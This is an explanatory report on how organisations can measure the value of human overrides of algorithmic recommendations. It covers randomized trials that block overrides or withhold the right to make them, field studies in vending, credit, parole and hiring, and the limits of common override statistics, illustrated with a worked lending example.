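The unit of randomization determines which side effects the trial can detect. Randomizing by reviewer gives the most units, but reviewers in the same office may copy one another or pass difficult files to a colleague who has the right to override. Randomizing by branch keeps those contacts within one group and lets the trial capture how local applicants respond, but a lender may have only a few branches. Switching the right on and off in alternate months lets the lender compare the same reviewers with and without it, but habits from one month may carry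 over into the next.

Switching by period is informative only if the dates are random. The Chinese lender described above moved from AI alone to AI with officers partly because it wanted different clients and partly because the government had capped interest rates. Comparing its profits before and after the change would mix the effects of these causes with the effect of the officers. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead studies variation among loans. It finds that officers add more to profits, beyond the AI's recommendations, when decisions use more soft information, and less when officers' incentives conflict with the lender's interests. This helps show where the right to override is likely to be valuable, but the lender did not assign that right at random.

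People may also need time to start using a new right. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices. The managers began to do so only after two months, so a six-week trial would have found no effect. They then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive.

Trials of the right to override need far more cases than trials that block overrides, because the cases where the reviewer and the algorithm agree add noise. At *k* = 20, the lender would need about 55,000 applications, or four and a half years' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 per 1,000 between reviewers with the right and the algorithm alone. Even that assumes that all reviewers are equally good and that one loan does not affect another. If the lender treats the gain from its overrides to approve as known,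 a blocking trial could detect the same difference with about 500 blocked overrides to decline.

| What the lender wants to know | Randomized blocking | Randomizing the right |
|---|---|---|
| Were the overrides good, and which kinds were best? | Yes, given enough overrides of each kind | Only on average, and only if the right works through overrides alone |
| What do review time and delay cost? | No, because reviewers read every file in both groups | Yes |
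| Does the right change how people handle other cases? | No | Yes |
| Do applicants or the algorithm's settings respond? | No | Only with large units and a long trial |
| What is protection against rare faults worth? | Only if a fault occurs during the trial | Only if a fault occurs during the trial |

Blocking is better for judging the overrides themselves because the lender knows which applicants its reviewers wanted to decline, including those who received loans anyway. When the lender withholds the right to override, nobody records which recommendations reviewers would have overridden. The lender could ask reviewers to note their objections without acting on them, but they may give such notes less thought than real decisions.

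The results of either kind of trial can go out of date when the algorithm changes. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, points out that people may rely less on a tool if its false alarm rate rises. It recommends studying how decision-makers react to the tool as part of designing a trial. It also suggests randomly assigning advisers to students to help separate the effect of human discretion from that of the tool.

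### Three kinds of right in vending machines

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, report a field experiment at a major Chinese vending company with more than 59,000 machines and 4,000 products, where an AI system decides how to restock the machines. The experiment randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules: no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine. A downward override stocks less of a product than the system proposes.

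| Compared with no overrides | Inventory | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | −1.28% | No harm found |

Because one group could not override the algorithm, the experiment compares having the right to override with using the algorithm alone, which few field studies do. Comparing the three groups also gives estimates of the value of an unrestricted right, the value of a limited right and the effect of adding a limit.

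Unrestricted overrides reduced both stock and sales, so their value depends on what it costs to hold stock. Consider a hypothetical operator that sells $100 of goods a month at a 30 percent margin and keeps $70 of stock in its machines. Losing 1.19 percent of sales would cost it about 36 cents of profit a month, and cutting stock by 1.95 percent would free $1.37. The operator would break even if holding a dollar of stock cost it about 26 cents a month, which is plausible only for goods that spoil quickly. The limited right to override is easier to judge because it reduced stock without a detectable loss of sales.

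The limit could have helped because workers made fewer overrides of the same kind, or because they chose better ones. The second explanation fits the group totals better. The limited group achieved about two-thirds of the free group's reduction in inventory. If its overrides had reduced sales by the same amount for each unit of inventory reduction, they would have cut sales by about 0.8 percent.

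Zhao and colleagues tested this with local average treatment effects and report that the results confirmed that workers with a limit chose better products to override. A local average treatment effect is the average effect of an action in the cases where random assignment changed whether someone took it. The simplest version divides the difference in results between two groups by the difference in how often they took the action.

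The lender could calculate the effect per override from a randomized trial of the right to override. If reviewers with the right earn $25,000 more per 1,000 applications than the algorithm alone, and override 150 recommendations per 1,000 while the other group overrides none, the effect is $25,000/150, or about $167 per override. This matches the figure found by adding up the overrides one by one. Because assignment is random, the lender does not need to know which applications the other group would have overridden.

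The vending company can learn something from the effect per override that it can't learn from the totals. A worker with a limit makes fewer overrides, so a smaller effect on total sales might just reflect there being fewer overrides. If the average override is better under the limit, workers must have some idea which of their overrides are worth making, since picking two at random would leave the average unchanged. The limit might also have made them think harder about each one.

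The calculation is valid only if the right affects results solely through the overrides. This is also one of the conditions under which the overrides and the option have the same value before costs. The calculation would be wrong if a worker who left out one product filled the space with another, or if having the right made workers more careful with the whole machine. It would also mislead the lender if the total included the cost of review. Dividing −$15,000 by 150 gives a loss of $100 per override, although the overrides made money and the loss came from reading the files.

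The gains from the limited right were largest for experienced workers, for products with high incentives and for products whose sales were still growing. Zhao and colleagues simulated a policy that tailored the right to these differences, and estimated that it would raise the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 percent. The company would need another trial to find out whether workers responded as predicted.

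### Merchants and trade creditors

Two older field experiments gave opposite answers about the value of discretion, partly because they tested different rights.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. They lowered it for products whose sales had levelled off or were declining, but raised it for products in the growth stage. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* interprets this as a sign that merchants have a greater advantage when the tool has little sales history to work from.

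The abstract describes a test of "providing discretionary power to merchants" but does not say what unit the retailer randomized, which affects the meaning of the 5.77 percent. If the retailer withheld the power from some merchants or stores, the figure may include changes in how merchants worked on products they did not override. If merchants made their overrides everywhere and the retailer carried out only some of them, the figure is closer to the value of particular overrides. Either way, the differences between products suggest that the retailer could do better by granting the power only for growing products than by granting or withholding it for all products.

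The other experiment concerns trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, which scores business customers and recommends a credit line for each. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board. In November 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 428 parent companies that use the service to two groups. One group received a slider that let its lenders raise or lower the recommended line, along with an email, a webinar and a banner explaining that they should use it to add private information. The other group saw no change. Neither group knew about the experiment.

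The experiment randomized access to a slider that made overriding convenient, together with encouragement to use it. Lenders without the slider could still depart from the recommendation to some extent, depending on their employer's rules. Before the experiment, the typical gap between the credit given and the recommended line was about 51 percent of that line in both groups. The slider widened the gap by 18 percentage points. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and doesn't show how the algorithm would have done alone.

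Costello and colleagues compared whole portfolios, whether or not a lender had used the slider for a given customer. Over the next two months, the share of lending that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13 percent more in the slider group than in the other. Costello and colleagues call these late payments "defaults", meaning payments that went from current to up to 30 days late. Loans in the slider group were also less likely to go to a collection agency.

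The gains came only from private companies without social media accounts. The slider made no measurable difference for public companies or for private ones with accounts. The researchers infer that modern scoring models already capture much of what lenders used to learn through personal contact. Lenders with the slider had worse payment results when several suppliers competed for the same customer, but they may have accepted that risk to win business.

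Sales orders rose 68 percent more in the slider group. This result needs more caution than the others because total lending did not rise more in that group, and it is hard to see how suppliers could win so many more orders without extending more credit. Much of the order data also comes from customers' projections. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), appeared in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, summarises it as showing larger declines in late payment and bigger orders after lenders departed from the model.

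| Study | What the experiment randomized | What the comparison group could do | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The right to override, free or limited, across 553 workers | Make no overrides | Free right: less stock but fewer sales. Limited right: less stock, no harm to sales |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Merchants' discretionary power; the abstract names no unit | Not specified in the abstract | Profitability down 5.77%, but up for growing products |
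| Costello and colleagues | Access to a slider for changing credit lines, across 428 parent companies | Depart from recommendations within their employer's rules | Late payments fell 13% more, but worse payment where suppliers competed |

Free discretion did badly in the two retail experiments and well in the credit experiment, but in all three it did best where the algorithm probably had the least information. The vending workers and parts merchants did best with growing products, and the trade creditors with companies that published little about themselves. The trade creditors also had a fixed amount to lend in the short run, so raising one customer's line meant cutting another's. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases. The fixed total may have worked a little like the vending limit, by forcing lenders to choose which customers deserved an exception.

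None of the three results measures the full value of the right to override. The vending and credit studies did not subtract the time people spent on overrides, and two months is too short to learn how lenders would cope with a failure of the credit model.

### A limited right as a policy of its own

An organisation can limit the right to override by capping the number of overrides, restricting them to certain kinds of cases or requiring a second person to approve them. Each of these is a separate human-plus-algorithm policy with its own value. An organisation can't work out that value by scaling down the result for an unrestricted right. In the vending experiment, the limited right kept most of one effect and removed the other.

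A limit on overrides works best when a few of them account for most of the gain. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models this for homelessness services, where a caseworker can override the default and move a household from emergency shelter to transitional housing. Most overrides in the model bring modest improvements, but a rare one brings a very large gain by preventing a safety crisis. Each override used leaves fewer for later, so the caseworker should use one only if the gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold is lower when more housing places are open.

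A limit on overrides can preserve most of their value. If 95 of 100 possible overrides would gain $100 each and the other 5 would gain $5,000 each, all 100 would be worth $34,500. Staff limited to 10 would keep $25,500, nearly three-quarters of the total, if they recognised the five large ones, but only $3,450 on average if they chose at random. The case for a limit therefore depends on whether people can tell their best overrides from the rest, which the local average treatment effects in the vending study help to establish.

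A limit on the number of overrides may save the lender little money, because reviewers would still have to read most files to find the best candidates. Limiting overrides to certain kinds of cases can save more. At *k* = 20, reviewing the 700 applications that the algorithm would approve costs 28, but the resulting 100 overrides to decline are worth nothing, because the 20 defaults avoided just offset the 80 good loans lost. Reviewing the 300 applications that the algorithm would decline costs 12, and the resulting 50 overrides to approve are worth 25. A lender that let its reviewers see only those 300 would have an option worth +13, compared with −15 for reviewing everything.

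This restriction would also remove the protection against the broken identity check, because the reviewers would never see the fraudulent applications that the algorithm approved. With one fault in 50 months, the restricted right is still worth more on average, at +13 compared with +5, but the lender would lose $1 million in the month of the fault. A limit on the number of overrides would also weaken the protection. Reviewers with 10 overrides a month could not stop 250 fraudulent loans, and a vending worker with two per machine could not correct a forecast that was wrong for every product in it. An organisation that limits overrides can keep this protection by letting staff halt the algorithm when they suspect a fault, without counting the halt against their limit.

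## What common override statistics compare

Few organisations run trials that block overrides or withhold the right to make them. Most judge overrides by statistics calculated from ordinary records. Six such statistics are common, and only two compare people's decisions with the algorithm's.

| Statistic | What it compares | When it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Nothing | As a sign that something has changed |
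| Default rate on loans approved against the score | Those loans with other loans | For overrides to approve only, and against the break-even rate |
| Share of overrides that experts later call appropriate | One person's judgement with another's | If the experts' judgement follows outcomes closely |
| Accuracy of risk classes before and after overrides | The final class with the algorithm's | If the class has no effect on the outcome |
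| Forecast value added | The error of the adjusted forecast with the error of the original | If true demand is known and a smaller error is worth money |
| Results of people who override often and people who rarely do | People | As a comparison of people, if cases reach them at random |

### The override rate

The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) defines the override rate as the number of overrides in a period divided by the number of applicants. For the lender in the example, this is 150 out of 1,000, or 15 percent. The manual also defines a separate rate for each direction of override. The lender's reviewers declined 100 of the 700 applicants above the cutoff (14 percent) and approved 50 of the 300 below it (17 percent).

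None of these rates depends on outcomes, so they are the same whether the overrides make or lose money. Supervisors use them as warning signs but disagree about what they indicate. The FDIC treats a high volume of exceptions (approved loans that break the bank's own guidelines) as a possible sign that standards have slipped, and a complete lack of exceptions as a possible sign that the guidelines are too general to limit risk. The European Central Bank supervises the euro area's largest banks, many of which rate borrowers with their own models. In its guide to those models, the ECB (2026) warns that too many overrides could mean the model is weak. A 15 percent override rate could therefore reflect lax staff, a poor model or neither.

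A sudden change in the rate is more informative. If the lender's rate jumped from 15 to 40 percent in a month, the staff, the applicants or the score must have changed. The cause may still be harmless. The FDIC notes that override rates might rise after a bank adopts a new scoring system, until the bank is reasonably confident in it.

The override rate also depends on what an organisation counts. The FDIC includes "policy overrides", which follow special rules that management has set for certain applications. The ECB counts only discretionary judgements, and treats automatic adjustments, such as one for a borrower more than 30 days late, as part of the rating system. Suppose 30 of the lender's 100 overrides to decline followed a company rule against recent bankruptcies. Its rate would be 15 percent on the wider definition and 12 percent on the narrower one. The definition also affects how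 much value to credit to reviewers, because the lender could program the rule and keep those 30 decisions without a reviewer.

Some organisations set a target for the override rate. The ECB expects banks to limit overrides, for example by capping the share of ratings that staff may change, and to be stricter about changes that make a borrower look safer. Suppose the lender applied the same principle and cut its rate to 10 percent by giving up its 50 overrides to approve. It would lose the $25,000 a month that they earn, whatever *k* is. It could also reach 10 percent by giving up a random 50 of its overrides to decline, which would gain it about $25,000 a month at *k* = 10 and nothing at *k* = 20.

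### Loans approved against the score

A lender can also track what happens to the loans it approves despite a failing score. The FDIC asks examiners to check how well banks compare exception loans with loans made within the guidelines. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used to require management to review tracking reports, including the performance of overrides, under its guidance on credit scoring (OCC, 1997). *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026), an April bulletin, rescinded this guidance and announced general principles for managing models, which are not enforceable. In the European Union, banks that use their own ratings are still legally required to analyse how borrowers with overridden ratings perform.

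In the loan example, 10 percent of the 50 loans approved against the score defaulted, compared with 5 percent of the 600 that the reviewer and the algorithm both approved. The 50 loans still earned $25,000 because their default rate was below the break-even rate. The algorithm would have declined all of them, so stopping the overrides because of their higher default rate would have meant losing that profit. Loans approved against a score will usually default more often than other loans even if the reviewer chooses well, since the applicants come from the riskier end of the ranking. The comparison with ordinary loans matters only if the lender has limited funds and each exception displaces another borrower.

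Record-keeping can distort the figure further. Banks usually mark exception loans with a code, and the FDIC asks examiners to check whether removing or changing codes makes the tracking unreliable. Suppose the lender removed the code from 20 loans because the borrowers now met its guidelines, and all 20 repaid. The 30 loans still coded would include all 5 defaults, so the reported default rate would rise from 10 to 17 percent with no additional defaults.

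Even a correct default rate covers only overrides to approve, so it leaves out *k*, the number of defaults avoided by the 100 overrides to decline.

| | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 15% | 15% |
| Default rate, loans approved against the score | 10% | 10% |
| Default rate, loans both approved | 5% | 5% |
| Value of all 150 overrides | −$25,000 | +$25,000 |

A monthly report with the first three rows would look the same whether the overrides lost $25,000 or gained it.

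### Asking another expert

Hospitals often assess overrides by expert review. A prescribing program warns a doctor about an allergy or a dangerous drug combination, and the doctor prescribes the drug anyway. Later, a panel of doctors or pharmacists reads the patient's record and decides whether the override was appropriate. The hospital reports the share of overrides judged appropriate.

This share compares the doctor with the panel. It would be good evidence about the value of overrides if the panel could judge better than the doctor what would have happened had the doctor followed the warning. The panel may have later test results, but it may lack things the patient told the doctor that were never recorded. If its members know that the patient came to no harm, they may be too forgiving. They may also have the same training as the doctor and so make the same mistakes.

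The share of appropriate overrides also depends on how readily the program warns. If it warns about every minor interaction, doctors are usually right to ignore it, and a hospital might find 90 percent of overrides appropriate mainly because most warnings were pointless. If the program warned only about more serious interactions, the easy overrides would disappear and the share could fall, even though the doctors' judgement was the same. The share also gives every override equal weight, so a fatal mistake counts no more than one that causes a rash.

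Banks use a related check for ratings that depend mainly on human judgement. The ECB expects them to have different analysts independently re-rate a sample of borrowers and to compare the results with thresholds set in advance. The ECB calls this a test of consistency. It doesn't show whether the ratings are accurate, because two analysts who agree may both be wrong. The ECB asks for a separate analysis of how overridden ratings perform.

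Suppose a senior officer at the lender re-reads the files of the 100 applicants whom the reviewer declined against the recommendation, and agrees with 85 of the decisions. Declining an applicant pays only if the chance of default is above 20 percent, so if the officer is right, about 17 or more of the 85 would have defaulted. That is impossible if *k* = 10, so the officer has probably repeated the reviewer's mistake. If *k* = 20, the officer may well be right. The lender would report 85 percent agreement in both cases, because the officer read the same files.

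### Risk classes before and after an override

Probation and parole agencies use algorithms to sort people into risk classes, and officers can move a person to a stricter or more lenient class. An agency can test these overrides by checking whether the final classes predict new arrests better than the algorithm's classes did. The ECB says banks should likewise check whether overrides improve a rating system's power to separate good borrowers from bad ones, and it considers comparing performance before and after the override particularly useful.

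Comparing the final class with the algorithm's class can make a correct override look wrong. A stricter class brings closer supervision, which may prevent the offence that would have shown the officer to be right. This problem is easy to miss because both classes are for the same person and the agency can see whether that person is arrested again.

In Georgia's parole system, for example, an algorithm scores each person from 1 to 10. It recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision, the strictest level, for 9 or 10. In the working paper *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people released on parole between 2013 and 2015, concentrating on 8,352 whose scores were next to a cutoff between levels. Officers had overridden the recommendation in about a quarter of these cases.

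Among people recommended for high supervision, 63.3 percent of those whom officers kept at that level had a new arrest within three years, compared with 56.3 percent of those whom officers moved to the stricter specialized supervision. Judged as predictions, the stricter overrides look like mistakes, because the people officers moved were arrested less often than the rest. But Assamidanov and Powell estimate that stricter overrides reduced new arrests by 5 to 8 percentage points, and they find no significant effect for lenient ones.

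Two invented cases show why the arrest rates cannot settle which reading is right. Suppose officers move 100 people from standard to high supervision.

| New arrests per 100 people | Officers judge risk well and supervision works | Officers judge risk badly and supervision does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| People left on standard supervision | 54 | 54 |
| People moved up, had they stayed on standard supervision | 60 | 50 |
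| People moved up, on high supervision | 50 | 50 |

The agency sees only the top and bottom rows, which are the same in both cases. An accuracy test would count the overrides as errors in both cases, even though they prevented ten arrests in one.

Assamidanov and Powell argue that the favorable reading is correct because officers were stricter with people who had more serious records. Their figures only partly support this. People moved to stricter supervision had more convictions for violence on average than those whose officers followed the algorithm, but they were older and had fewer arrests for drugs and felonies, which would usually point to a lower risk of arrest. Accounting for criminal history shrinks the estimated effect from 8 to 6 points, so unrecorded differences could explain more of it. The paper describes the assignment of officers to parolees as random, but the analysis compares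 people with and without overrides, and officers chose who got one. Its tables are also inconsistent about whether 1,254 overrides were strict and 941 lenient or the other way round.

To tell the two explanations apart, Georgia could randomly block some of the stricter overrides and supervise those people at the recommended level. In the invented cases, 60 of every 100 of those people would be arrested again if the officers had judged well, and 50 if they had not.

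Bank ratings can have the same problem in a milder form. The ECB describes banks that use ratings to trigger early collection calls and other responses to borrowers in trouble. If an analyst downgrades a borrower and the resulting calls prevent a default, the downgrade will count as an error. Comparing ratings before and after overrides is most reliable when nobody acts on the ratings, which is also when their accuracy matters least.

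### Forecast value added

Companies that plan stock often start from a software forecast, which a planner can adjust. Forecast value added measures how much the adjustment reduces or increases the forecast's error. Of the six statistics, it comes closest to measuring the value of overrides. It compares the adjusted forecast with the software's forecast for the same product, and a company can score every adjustment as long as it learns the true demand.

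*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) applies the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products, though results varied between datasets. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. They were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners tend to be optimistic.

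"Just over half" is the share of products whose error fell, and it doesn't measure how much the error changed. If planners reduced the error by 2 units on each of 52 products and increased it by 5 units on each of the other 48, the error would fall for most products, but the total error would rise by 136 units.

A smaller error may also be worth nothing. Doherty (2023), in *Forecast Value Added*, an article for the software company Lokad, points out that the method assumes greater accuracy is worth pursuing. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 units, a planner raises this to 125, and customers want 110. The planner's error is 15 units and the software's is 10, so the value added is −5. But if a lost sale costs the shop $10 and an unsold unit costs $1, stocking 100 would have lost $100 and stocking 125 lost $15, so the adjustment saved $85. Some of the apparent optimism in upward adjustments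 could be planners guarding against empty shelves, although a company would do better to keep the forecast unbiased and decide separately how much extra stock to add.

Forecast value added also leaves out the cost of planners' time. An adjustment that barely improves the forecast may cost more than it saves, as the lender's overrides did at *k* = 20 once the cost of reading every file was included.

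### Managers who override often

Another approach is to compare the people who override most with those who override least. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, did this for 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from high to low potential. Managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked. An "exception" was hiring an applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired.

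The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, and workers hired with it stayed in the job substantially longer than those hired without it. This comparison measures the value of the test, not of managers' exceptions to it. For the period with the test, the data cover about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires by 445 managers. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after adjusting for the ratings of the applicants in their pool. Length of stay matters to these firms because the median worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first several weeks in paid training.

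The exceptions might have brought in people who left sooner but worked better. The researchers also had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and they found no evidence that exceptions raised it. In the published version, Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, not only because they have information the test doesn't capture.

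The comparison is between managers, who differ in more than their use of exceptions. Consider two hypothetical managers who each hire 100 people.

| | Frequent overrider | Rare overrider |
|---|---|---|
| Hires that followed the test | 60, staying 90 days on average | 95, staying 110 days on average |
| Exceptions | 40, staying 100 days on average | 5, staying 100 days on average |
| Average stay, all hires | 94 days | 109.5 days |

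The frequent overrider does worse overall, but that manager's exceptions stayed longer than the manager's hires who were chosen according to the test. The worse overall result might come from an unpleasant workplace, and banning exceptions there could make matters worse. The table cannot prove this either, because nobody knows how long the green applicants whom the manager passed over would have stayed.

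Hoffman and colleagues contrast their method with an experiment that gives discretion to some managers and not others, and acknowledge that their method depends on two assumptions. The first is that exceptions reflect managers' choices. The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one declined would seem to have made an exception. The second is that applicants with the same rating are equally good, on average, whether the manager makes many exceptions or few. This could fail if a manager hires a yellow applicant because that month's green ones were poor. The researchers run further tests to address both concerns.

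Even if both assumptions hold, the result shows only that managers who make many exceptions would do better with fewer. Making none could still be worse, because the managers who did better may have made a few good exceptions. People who override often also don't always override badly. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, the bail judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges.

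### Questions to ask about a claimed value

Suppose the lender's manager reports that overrides earned $25,000 last month. Anyone who relies on that figure should ask:

- Which policies does it compare? At *k* = 20, the reviewer with the algorithm earns $25,000 more than the algorithm alone, and $135,000 more than the staff would earn alone.
- Which cutoff did the algorithm have? With the loose cutoff in the earlier example, the same reviewer is $25,000 ahead of the algorithm as deployed and $25,000 behind it at a matched approval rate.
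- Which cases does it cover? The 50 overrides to approve earned $25,000 by themselves, whatever the 100 overrides to decline were worth.
- Which payoff does it use? At *k* = 20, the overrides add $25,000 to the lender's earnings but result in 20 fewer correct decisions. Neither figure includes the harm to applicants who would have repaid.
- Which costs does it subtract? Reading all 1,000 files costs $40,000, which turns the gain into a loss of $15,000.
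- Where did the missing outcomes come from? If the manager gave the declined applicants the 5 percent default rate of other borrowers, the overrides would seem to have lost $50,000. A default rate from loans that the lender made to a random share of those applicants would be much better evidence.
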